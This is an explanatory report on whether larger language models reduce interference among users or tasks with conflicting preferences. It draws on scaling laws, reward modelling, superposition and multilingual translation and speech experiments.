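# Model scale and interference among users with conflicting preferences

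## What does it mean for users to interfere with one another inside one model?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model on examples. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model with further training in answering requests. One such model can serve millions of people, who all share its parameters. They differ in language, background and what they consider a good answer, so training that improves the model for some may make it worse for others.

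**Interference** is the loss of quality that one group or task suffers because developers also trained the same parameters for others. Many researchers call it negative transfer. In *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) measure it as the group's error after training with the other group's data minus its error after training without that data. A positive difference means there is interference.

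Google researchers saw this interference when they first put several languages into one translation network. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one model to translate English into both German and French, and compared it with two separate models of the same size. They used BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). German had less training data, so they tried repeating its examples until both languages had equal shares. French then scored 36.84, down from 38.95 with a separate model, while German rose slightly, from 24.67 to 24.97. With the data in its natural proportions, French lost only 0.79 points but German lost 2.06. The mix of training data therefore affected which language's readers got worse translations. Sharing a model can also help, as it did for Spanish, which gained 0.90 points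 from joint training with Portuguese.

### What the users share

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For text, the loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30. Training takes a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on that batch, and moves on to the next batch.

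A training batch usually mixes examples from many people. Because they all share one set of parameters, any update that lowers the loss on one person's examples also changes the model's predictions for everyone else. When two people's examples would move the parameters in opposite directions, the updates partly cancel, and the side with more examples has the larger effect.

How much damage interference does depends partly on the model's **capacity**, the number of distinct patterns it can learn and keep, which grows with the number of parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random strings of bits. These strings contain no regularities, so a model can lower its loss on them only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with one billion parameters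 would store about 450 megabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate, about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with invented facts. Both figures measure rote storage, and neither converts directly into a number of users or tastes that a model can keep separate, but they support the general claim that capacity rises roughly in proportion to size.

Researchers working on multilingual models attributed interference to limited capacity early on. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a "curse of multilinguality," in which each language added past a certain number made a model of fixed size worse at all of them. Using a larger model eased the problem.

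### What size can and cannot reduce

The standard description of how loss depends on size comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A, B, a and b are fitted positive constants.

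- A/N^a is the cost of limited size. Even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of an ideal predictor, and the shortfall shrinks towards zero as N grows.
- B/D^b is the cost of limited training. It shrinks towards zero as the model sees more text.
- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. Many different words can follow "My sister lives in", and the best possible predictor can only spread its probability over them sensibly.

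E does not contain N, so it does not fall with model size. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They re-estimated the constants from data they reconstructed from a published graph: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values and a trillion tokens of training text, going from one billion to 100 billion parameters cuts A/N^a from 0.36 to 0.07 and the predicted loss from 2.26 to 1.97. This extrapolates well beyond the largest models in the data. A model of any size would still have a loss above 1.82.

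The original fit had put E at 1.69, so its exact value is less certain than its role. E also depends on what the predictor sees. If the text before "My sister lives in" mentions that the whole family stayed in Lisbon, the next word is easier to guess, and an ideal predictor's loss falls. E is therefore specific to a set of inputs and data. The general term is **loss floor**, the lowest average error that a model of any size can reach on given inputs and data.

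### Learning from people's comparisons

Predicting text does not by itself produce helpful answers, so developers also collect human judgments. Users' preferences enter most directly through these judgments. In the usual procedure, which Lambert (2026) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators see a prompt and two possible responses and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a **reward model**, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as the response's score. They then use the reward model to train a chatbot or to select among its answers.

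Annotators supply choices, not scores, so the developer needs a rule that links the two. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores r and s, the probability that a person prefers the response with score r is

P = e^r / (e^r + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − r))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the reward model gives a short answer a score of 2 and a long answer a score of 1. The formula then predicts that a person picks the short one with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked the short answer, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the annotator picked the long answer, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap. After many thousands of comparisons the scores settle,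 and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

The formula does not include the annotator's identity. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one shared truth. That assumption is reasonable when someone misreads a response or clicks the wrong button, but less so when two people want different things.

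Interference among users is easiest to see in a **pooled model**, which developers train on everyone's data together, with no information about who supplied each example. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not available to the model. The annotator's identity is one of its main cases. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a company's chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on the pooled feedback gives such information a low score, so the chatbot learns to offer less of it. This benefits most users slightly but does great harm to the students who needed the grant.

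The example is hypothetical, but there is some experimental evidence that pooling opposed preferences does harm. In *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026), a model trained on the combined data of simulated users was a poor starting point for adapting to individuals. On an artificial dataset, it was worse than starting from random values.

*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* suggests, as a plausible explanation, that batches containing opposing preferences push the parameters in inconsistent directions.

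### Different inputs and identical inputs

Users can interfere with one another inside one model for quite different reasons. Suppose one person writes to a chatbot in Spanish and another writes in Finnish. Because the model receives different text from each, a single function could give both users good answers in their own languages. A small model may still answer one or both badly because it lacks the capacity to learn two languages well. This kind of interference is a **capacity conflict**, in which one function could give all the users the answers they want because their inputs differ, but a small model cannot learn all of those answers.

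Suppose two people both type "Why did the Roman Republic fall?", but one wants two sentences and the other wants two pages. If the model receives only the question, it receives exactly the same input from both. It can write two sentences, two pages or something in between, or vary its answer at random, but none of these reliably gives each person the length they want. Their preferences are **contradictory targets**, meaning different desired outputs for exactly the same input, so no single function of that input satisfies everyone.

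In statistical terms, the Spanish and Finnish writers differ in the distribution of their inputs, while the two history readers differ in the distribution of right answers for a given input. Zhang and colleagues list both among the ways two sets of data can diverge. Either can cause interference, and comparing joint with separate training does not alone show which one did.

Users' targets for the same prompt no longer contradict each other once the model also receives information that distinguishes the users. Providing this information is called **conditioning**, and it lets the model answer the same prompt differently for different users. The information may be a label, a profile or a sentence such as "I prefer short answers".

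In translation, the English sentence "Hello, how are you?" has one right output for a Spanish reader and another for a Finnish reader, so a model that received only the sentence would have contradictory targets. Johnson and colleagues solved this by adding a marker at the start of each sentence to name the target language. The marker makes the inputs differ, so any remaining interference comes from the model's capacity and training.

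Ordinary users seldom attach such a marker, but their messages may contain a **cue**, anything in the input that gives information about which group a user belongs to, such as wording, dialect or a stated opinion. For example, a student who mentions a part-time job while asking about college fees unintentionally gives the chatbot a hint about the Pell Grant.

### The case for expecting interference to disappear

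Anyone who has watched language models improve has some reason to think that interference will take care of itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Interference comes from scarce capacity.
2. Capacity grows with model size.
3. Models keep growing.
4. So interference is temporary.

There is good evidence that scarce capacity causes interference in at least some settings. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) found it mainly in models that were very small relative to their training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the advantage of larger models to weaker competition between tasks for the same parameters. The storage measurements by Morris and colleagues support the link between capacity and model size.

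The claim that models keep growing is weaker than it seems. Morris and colleagues observe that parameter counts have stayed "stagnant in the billions" while training data has expanded. Developers can also improve a model without enlarging it. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, to train a model with 70 billion on four times as much text, and the smaller model did better. An optimist can grant this and claim only that interference would vanish if models became large enough.

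A more serious objection is that interference does not always come from scarce capacity. Scarce capacity explains the conflict between the Spanish and Finnish writers, but not the one between the two people who asked about Rome. A model may have ample room to learn both the short answer and the long one and still have no basis for choosing between them, because extra parameters do not add the missing information to the input. In the scaling formula, capacity conflict belongs to A/N^a, which shrinks as the model grows, whereas contradictory targets raise E, which does not shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to ordinary text, so the numbers do not carry over to human preferences, but the division between an ideal predictor's error and the additional error of a limited model applies to both.

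The supporting experiments also conditioned their models on the task, so the models didn't have to infer it. Shaham and colleagues put a language marker on every example, and Huang and colleagues gave each task its own output layer in their simplified experiments. The results are sound evidence about capacity conflict, but they don't show what happens in a pooled model whose users disagree about the same prompt.

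The optimist can reply that two real conversations are rarely identical to the last word, and that a larger model might pick up cues a smaller one misses, so many apparent contradictions would become differences between inputs. The strength of this reply depends on how often people who disagree send the same input, and on how much their messages reveal about what they want.

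## Why can a larger model keep apart what a smaller one mixes up?

A small model can often learn a task when trained on it alone, yet fail at it when more common tasks share its parameters. Huang and colleagues studied why this happens and why it happens less in larger models. They began with a model simple enough to solve exactly, then looked for the same behaviour in language models. They attribute the failure to tasks competing for the model's capacity rather than to contradictory training targets.

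### Which features a small model keeps

The simple model has two parts. An encoder turns each input, a list of 1,024 random numbers, into a shorter list of N numbers, where N is the encoder's **width**. A decoder then computes the answer from the shorter list. All tasks share one encoder, but each has its own decoder.

A task's answer depends on several **features** of the input. Each feature is a weighted sum of the input numbers, which one can picture as a direction in space. Different tasks use directions at right angles to one another. A feature's strength is the average squared error from ignoring it.

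The best use of a limited width follows in four steps:

1. If the encoder keeps a feature, the decoder can recover that part of the answer exactly.
2. If the encoder drops a feature, the numbers it passes on contain no information about it, because the input varies independently in each direction. The decoder can only guess the average, and the resulting error equals the feature's strength.
3. A task that supplies a share π of the training examples contributes π times its error to the average loss. Dropping a feature of strength λ therefore adds π × λ to the loss. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's **utility**.
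4. An encoder of width N has room for N features, so the loss is lowest when it keeps the N features with the highest utilities. Splitting one place between two features gives a loss somewhere between those from keeping either one, so it never beats keeping the better one.

The lowest possible loss at width N is then

loss(N) = sum of π × λ over all the features outside the top N

A rare task has a small π, so all its features have low utility even if the task is no harder than the others. The encoder represents the task's first feature only when it is wide enough for every feature of higher utility and one more. This minimum width is the critical width for the rare task.

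### A worked example

Suppose task A supplies 95% of the training examples and task B supplies 5%. Each task has five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. A's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. B's first feature has a utility of 0.05 and its second 0.0125. B's first feature therefore ranks fifth overall, behind four of A's.

| Width | Features the encoder keeps | Error on A | Error on B |
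|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's first | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| 4 | A's first four | 0.04 | 1.46 |
| 5 | A's first four, B's first | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 6 | All of A's, B's first | 0 | 0.46 |
| 7 | All of A's, B's first two | 0 | 0.21 |
| 10 | All ten | 0 | 0 |

At width 4, the model's error of 1.46 on task B is the same as it would get by always guessing the average, so it has learned nothing about B. A separate model of width 4, trained only on B's examples, would keep four of B's features and have an error of 0.04. The interference is therefore 1.42 for B and zero for task A. At width 10, neither task has any interference.

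Limited width forces some loss, and the weight each task gets in training determines how that loss is divided between A and B. B's first feature overtakes A's fourth once B supplies more than one seventeenth of the examples, about 5.9%. Raising B's share from 5% to 6% would therefore make a model of width 4 keep B's first feature instead of A's fourth. If the developer gave both tasks equal weight, the same model would keep two features of each, and both errors would be 0.21.

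Huang and colleagues tested the ranking rule by training such models on 32 tasks of unequal frequency, and the errors closely matched the predictions. They also tested a simplified version with one feature per task. At the widths tested, a model of width N learned the N most common tasks. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help with the other tasks, where the error stayed near that of guessing the average.

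The order in which a model learns features depends on more than how common each task is. When the researchers made some tasks more complex by spreading their answers over more features, the models learned some features of rare tasks before the weaker features of more common ones. A small group of users is therefore most at risk when serving it well requires many separate features that each improve only a few answers.

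### Why a small model keeps forgetting

The ranking describes the best encoder for each width, but training still has to find that encoder, and examples of a rare task appear far apart. Huang and colleagues use the smallest possible case, an encoder of width 1 and two tasks with one feature each, to show what can happen between those examples.

The encoder's single direction lies at some angle θ from the common task's feature. Its error is sin²θ on the common task and cos²θ on the rare one. Every common example turns the direction towards the common feature, and every rare example turns it back. At a given angle the two turns are equally large, so the more frequent examples win over time. If G common examples follow a rare one, the fraction of its effect that remains is about

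e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of each training step. With η = 0.01, about 14% remains after 100 common examples and 0.25% after 300. The next rare example then has almost nothing to build on, and the cycle of update and forgetting starts again. With an encoder of width 2, one direction settled on each task, even though the rare task supplied only a tenth of the examples.

A wider model breaks the cycle by learning the common tasks well. The size of an update depends on the remaining error, so examples of those tasks then barely change the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the common tasks' combined update, proportional to the square root of their remaining error. If that error falls to a quarter, the limit falls by half. What the model has learned from a rare example is then more likely to survive until the next one.

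To test whether the problem was forgetting rather than a shortage of examples, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied the missing examples in one batch so the total stayed the same. Narrow models learned something from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide models kept enough to improve each time. Longer gaps hurt models of every width, but narrow ones much more.

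### The same pattern in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models used OLMo, a design with openly available code. The researchers added examples of two artificial tasks that would not otherwise have appeared in the text.

For both tasks, the researchers picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example was two of these tokens followed by a third that marked whether the first number was smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stood for true. The other task was addition modulo 100, where the third token stood for the last two digits of the sum. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs out of training. A model could not have memorised the answers for those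 pairs, so it had to work out the hidden numbering to do well on them.

The examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks from rarer examples than smaller ones needed, and also did well on pairs they had not seen. For the comparison task, the benefit of size depended on how rare the examples were. With 10 to 100 examples in each batch of about four million tokens, models of different sizes but similar general language skill were about equally good at the task. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving, each at a different loss. This suggests that small models fail the rarest groups first, and that moderately common groups may notice little difference between model sizes.

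Spacing mattered here too. When the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models ended with a higher loss on the task, even though they were trained on the same number of examples.

The researchers also looked for interference in the training updates. A **gradient** lists how fast the loss rises with each parameter, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines gradients as conflicting when this number is negative. Its remedy is to remove the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other's before each update, which requires no extra parameters.

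Huang and colleagues measured the similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from the rare comparison task, using the neurons most involved in that task. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters and practically zero (0.00008 ± 0.02) in the model with one billion. Ordinary text therefore hardly moved the larger model in the direction that mattered for the comparison task.

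The small model's average similarity of 0.10 is positive, so on average ordinary text pushed the model slightly towards the rare task, which is not conflict in the sense above. The evidence for interference is that the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, which Huang and colleagues attribute to random collisions between the two directions. They measured this on one task and one small set of neurons, and did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long on their data. They present their account as one of several partial explanations of why size helps.

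Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold with invented facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, they mixed 320,000 made-up biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on it. Models below a certain size recalled almost none of the biographical details, while models just above it recalled more than 60%. This threshold size rose as the biographies' share of the training text fell.

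Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, because a model reaches the lowest loss by using its capacity where each unit reduces the loss most. This is another form of the utility ranking, and it also explains the sudden jump. All the biographies were about equally frequent and equally hard to store, so they became worth storing at about the same model size. More training did little for a model below that size. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Keeping fewer biographies and showing each one more often did help, as the ranking predicts.

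### Directions that barely overlap

In the simple model, every feature takes up one whole dimension, so ten features need a width of ten. Language models need less width per feature. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that these models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. This works because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles.

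Such directions overlap less as the space gains dimensions. When there are many more directions than dimensions, their squared overlap is typically about one divided by the width. Two random directions have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.07 in the 20-million-parameter OLMo model, which has a width of 192, and 0.02 in the one-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 2,048. Gradients are not random directions, so these numbers show only the trend to expect. Liu and colleagues found that four families of openly available language models pack their features in this way, and that the part of the loss that depends on width falls about as fast as the overlaps do.

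Dense packing changes how much width a model needs. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct inputs with 10,000 possible features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and dropped the rest. Above a critical width, the networks represented all of them. That width grows roughly in proportion to

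E × ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active in one input. For these inputs the formula gives 265, up to a constant factor. Doubling the number of features to 20,000 raises it only to 300.

This is encouraging for a model with many kinds of users. In the first model, twice as many equally demanding groups need twice the width, but here extra groups need little extra width as long as each message involves only a few of the features. The networks still represented common features first, and Guo and colleagues found that unequal frequencies raised the critical width. Some error also remained above the critical width. It fell in inverse proportion to the width, so on this account making a model larger steadily reduces capacity conflict but never eliminates it.

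Researchers have also linked near-right angles between gradients to less forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) trained networks on one task after another. In wider networks, the gradients of later tasks were closer to right angles with those of the first task, and the networks forgot less of it. The reason is less clear. One theory holds that the parameters of a very wide network hardly move during training, so new tasks barely disturb old ones. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested this and found that the parameters still moved a good deal, even in networks wider than those in practical use. Width may well reduce forgetting, but this theory does not explain how it would do so in ordinary networks.

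The benefit of size also depends on how much a model has already stored. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and Spanish text and then continued with Spanish alone. They prevented nearly all forgetting by also training the model on text it had generated itself. This stopped working when the earlier training had nearly filled the model's capacity, and the model could then learn new material only by overwriting old material. A large model already trained on a lot of data may therefore have less room for a new group of users than its parameter count suggests.

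### How much should tasks share?

In the earlier paper *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) reached a similar conclusion about width but also identified a drawback. Their model also has a shared encoder and a separate output for each task. In their basic case, each task needs exactly one direction. They proved that if the encoder's width is at least the number of tasks, one set of parameters can give every task the solution it would have reached alone. Interference is then zero, regardless of the tasks' frequencies.

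Too much width also stops tasks from helping one another. A task with few examples benefits when a related task has already shaped the encoder they share, but a very wide model no longer has to share. Wu, Zhang and Ré tested this on six text-classification tasks. Their joint model did best on average with a width of 100, while the best separate models had a combined width of 1,205. Sharing at that width raised accuracy on four of the tasks but lowered it on the other two. For classifying questions by type, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

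They also showed that two tasks with almost the same solution can still harm each other if their inputs vary in different ways. A small encoder then uses its width for the directions that matter for one task's inputs and fits the other's poorly. So two groups of users could agree on what a good answer is and still interfere with each other because they write about different things.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, looked for the width at which sharing starts to work. Their smallest network received four binary digits. Two easy tasks were to copy a single digit, and two harder tasks were to report whether two digits differed. They trained a separate network on each of four pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair about the first two digits and the other about the last two.

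At width 3, a network got a harder task right about 95% of the time when its other task was easy. When both were hard, its accuracy on each fell to about 87%. The two tasks' gradients also conflicted most strongly at this width, with an average cosine similarity of −0.81 over all pairs. From width 7 upwards, every network solved both tasks perfectly.

The researchers summarise such results with a number, S, borrowed from a test in quantum physics. They score each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, multiply the two scores for each input and average the products. They then add the averages for three of the pairs and subtract the average for the pair of harder tasks. If a task's pattern of right and wrong answers did not depend on its partner, S could not exceed 2. S peaked at 2.31 at width 3 and settled at 2.00 from width 7. When the researchers adapted Qwen3-8B, a language model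 with about eight billion parameters, to four reading and reasoning tasks, S reached 2.05 with few adjustable parameters and returned to 2.00 with many.

These results fit the capacity account, but S adds little information beyond the accuracies. S equals 2 whenever every answer is right, so its return to 2 mostly means that the networks had learned their tasks. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the researchers paired examples from different tasks at random, so S could exceed 2 only if a task's accuracy depended on the task it was paired with, which is visible in the accuracies themselves. A value below 2 does not show that tasks are compatible, because a model that has learned nothing also scores low. The Qwen3-8B experiment also used only three training runs per setting, and the researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

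### The model always knows which task it faces

The simple model of Huang and colleagues rests on two assumptions that have opposite effects on how far it applies to users.

The simple model probably exaggerates interference by assuming that different tasks use separate features. People's needs overlap more than that. Spanish and Finnish writers may both ask how to fill in a tax form, and much of what the model learns from one group can serve the other. When two tasks share a feature, its utilities for the two tasks add up, so a rare task can benefit from a feature the model has already learned for a common one. If B's first feature in the example were the same as A's first, the model would learn it at width 1 instead of width 5.

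The other assumption is that every example comes with the correct task number, which selects the decoder. This is the strongest form of conditioning, and it makes even opposite demands easy to satisfy. Suppose that for every input, B's users wanted the negative of the answer A's users wanted. The two tasks would then share all five features, and an encoder of width 5 would serve both perfectly, because B's decoder could reverse the sign. Wu, Zhang and Ré observe the same thing in their own model, where two exactly opposite tasks need a width of only 1.

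The language-model experiments had no separate decoders, but their inputs distinguished the tasks. Ordinary text almost never contains a string like "address analyze", so those words alone were enough to identify the task. Each invented biography likewise began with a different name. None of these experiments included two people who sent the same input but wanted different answers.

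## How far has interference shrunk with size where it has been measured?

To find out whether interference shrinks as models grow, researchers have to train a model of each size twice, once on all the tasks together and once on the task of interest alone. The best-controlled study, by Shaham and colleagues, did this for translation. Experiments on speech and robot control mostly agree with its results, but a larger translation study found that interference kept shrinking without reaching zero.

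### Translation from English into 15 languages

Shaham and colleagues measure interference as

(L_separate − L_joint) / L_separate

where L is the loss on test sentences. A negative value means interference, and a positive value means that joint training helped. Suppose a model trained only on Spanish has a loss of 2.0, and a joint model has a loss of 2.2 on the same Spanish sentences. The measure is then −0.1, or 10% interference. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the joint model has to fit all its languages into the space that the other model uses for one.

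The experiments used models of four sizes, with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters, which differed only in width. In the main experiment, every model trained on the same 15.2 million English-Spanish sentence pairs. The joint models also trained on varying amounts of French, Czech, Russian and Chinese. When Spanish made up 20% of the data, the two smaller joint models did much worse on Spanish than models of the same size trained on Spanish alone. The joint model with 176 million parameters showed no interference, and the one with 704 million clearly beat its Spanish-only counterpart.

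The size at which interference disappeared depended on the amount of data. A 44-million-parameter model trained on a quarter of the Spanish data switched from gain to loss at the same mix of languages as a 176-million-parameter model trained on all of it. The number of parameters per training example therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters alone.

The choice of the other language mattered mainly when Spanish data was scarce. With only 118,000 Spanish sentence pairs, French helped more than Chinese, which is much less similar to Spanish. With the full Spanish data, the difference nearly vanished at every model size. Dividing a fixed 15.2 million examples among 14 other languages instead of giving them all to one helped slightly when Spanish data was scarce and made almost no difference otherwise.

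The researchers also trained joint models on all 15 languages in their natural proportions, from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English, with the separate model's score first and the joint model's second. The last column shows how many languages scored lower with joint training.

| Parameters | French | German | Gujarati | Languages that lost, out of 15 |
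|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 35.1 / 31.9 | 24.1 / 15.7 | 1.6 / 2.5 | 13 |
| 44 million | 38.4 / 36.2 | 26.1 / 20.8 | 1.8 / 4.9 | 9 |
| 176 million | 40.1 / 39.6 | 25.9 / 24.1 | 1.0 / 8.2 | 7 |
| 704 million | 40.0 / 40.7 | 25.8 / 26.5 | 1.3 / 10.3 | 0 |

German lost more than any other language in the smallest model. There was enough German data to train a good separate model, but German made up only 2.4% of the joint model's examples. Gujarati had so little data that even a joint model with limited capacity for each language was better than a separate one.

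Giving rare languages more weight when training a small model mostly shifts the loss in quality from one language to another. At 11 million parameters, the strongest reweighting raised Romanian's score from 15.6 to 21.7 but lowered Czech's from 16.7 to 14.5. At 704 million parameters, it lowered Czech's score from 23.4 to 21.9 and did nothing for Romanian, which already scored 26.1 without it.

Extra capacity in the joint model explains only part of the improvement in the table. The separate French model stopped improving at 176 million parameters, which made it easier for the joint model to overtake it. Training length also matters, because every model could train for up to 100,000 steps, but only about 2.4% of the joint model's training examples were for German, compared with all of the separate model's. A small joint model may therefore translate German badly partly because it has trained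 on fewer German examples.

### Speech recognition

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) adjusted for this difference in practice. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* describes Whisper, a family of OpenAI models that turn speech into text. They trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English translations.

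The researchers compared joint models with models trained only to transcribe English, and tested both on English speech. Only 65% of a joint model's computing went into English transcription, so they matched the models by the computing used for that task. Small joint models made more errors than small English-only ones, but joint models improved faster with scale, and the largest did better than their English-only counterparts. The largest joint models were slightly better even without this adjustment, when the English-only models had used more computing for English.

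This is good evidence that interference can turn into a benefit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models were also trained with more compute. It also covers only English, the language with by far the most data. Shaham and colleagues found that the effects of sharing differ greatly between languages with much data and those with little, so we can infer little from the English result about how sharing affects Whisper's Swahili, for example.

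### Evidence that interference persists

An earlier study, *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020), reported more pessimistic results. It trained small models on Wikipedia text in six languages. For each language, it compared a model trained on that language alone with one trained on that language plus English, using three tasks scored out of 100. Adding English lowered the average score from 86.9 to 84.7 for finding names in text, from 91.4 to 88.4 for labelling parts of speech, and from 62.0 to 58.6 for answering questions. Only Swahili improved. Scores fell for Hindi and Telugu even though they had little data, which surprised researchers who had mostly seen such losses in languages with plenty of data.

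Wang and colleagues also compared their small single-language models with XLM-100, a model with 827 million parameters trained on 100 languages. XLM-100's averages were within a point of theirs on all three tasks. Its averages were also higher than those of the small two-language models, as one would expect if capacity were the problem. But the small single-language models were better at finding names in four of the six languages, which could mean that interference persists in much larger models. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because XLM-100 also had far more training and there was no single-language model of its size.

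In another test, Wang and colleagues gave each language its own copy of some layers. This recovered most of the loss, raising the score for finding names from 84.7 to 86.5. But the models became much worse at applying what they had learned from English examples to the other language, where the score fell from 57.4 to 13.8. Separating languages inside a model can thus remove interference but sacrifice the main benefit of sharing.

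The strongest evidence of persistence comes from Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to one billion parameters. Most handled two language pairs at once, such as English to German and English to Chinese, and the researchers varied each pair's share of the training examples. The formula they fitted to the loss on each pair was

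L(N) = F + B × N^(−a)

where N is the number of parameters, F is the loss floor, and B and a are positive constants. A pair's share of the data changed B but had no clear effect on a or F.

The researchers then asked how large a separate model for one language pair would have to be to match the joint model on that pair. They call this size the effective number of parameters. It was the same fraction f of the joint model's real size for small and large models. For translation out of English, f roughly equaled the pair's share of the data, although a pair with only 5% of the examples had an f above 0.15.

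A constant f has a definite consequence for interference:

1. A separate model of size N has a loss of F + B₁ × N^(−a), where B₁ is the value of B for separate training.
2. A joint model of size N performs like a separate model of size f × N, so its loss is F + B₁ × (f × N)^(−a).
3. The difference between them is B₁ × N^(−a) × (f^(−a) − 1).

If f is below 1, the last factor is positive and does not depend on N, so the difference shrinks as the model grows but never reaches zero or turns into a gain. For example, if a is 0.3 and f is one half, the joint model's loss above the floor is 23% higher than the separate model's at every model size. Increasing N tenfold halves both models' loss above the floor, and so halves the difference between them.

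This seems to contradict Shaham and colleagues, whose largest joint model beat every separate one. The amount of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Fernandes and colleagues had 600 million sentence pairs for translating English into each language, so a separate model had little to gain from a second language's data. Shaham and colleagues had 15 million Spanish pairs, so the benefit of extra data from other languages could outweigh the harm from interference.

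The two studies may also have covered different parts of the same curve. At a 20% share, the Spanish experiment needed 176 million parameters for 15 million pairs. If the requirement grew in proportion to the data, 600 million pairs would need about seven billion parameters, well above the one billion at which Fernandes and colleagues stopped. Their formula, however, predicts that the difference would remain at seven billion. Both predictions are extrapolations, since neither study tested models of that size.

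The studies agree that translation into English causes much less interference. Shaham and colleagues found it only in their smallest model, when the data far exceeded the model's capacity. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, a language pair with 5% of the examples performed as if it had more than 30% of the parameters. Either English is an unusually easy output language to share, or reading several languages takes less separate capacity than writing them. If the second explanation is right and applies beyond translation, users who ask for similar answers in different ways should interfere with each other less than users who need different kinds of answers.

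More recent language models show little harm at sizes of one to three billion parameters. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) trained models with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English. Increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400 left the English loss at 2.678 when those languages had their natural proportions. When the researchers gave the rarest languages more weight, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which they attribute partly to the poor quality of the text in those languages.

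In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text fixed and added up to 135 billion tokens of English. The loss on the other languages hardly changed in models with either 1.1 billion or 3 billion parameters. Interference can therefore be small at these sizes, but the results don't show how it shrinks as models grow. *ATLAS* (2025) also reports only a mild penalty for adding languages, which developers can offset by enlarging the model.

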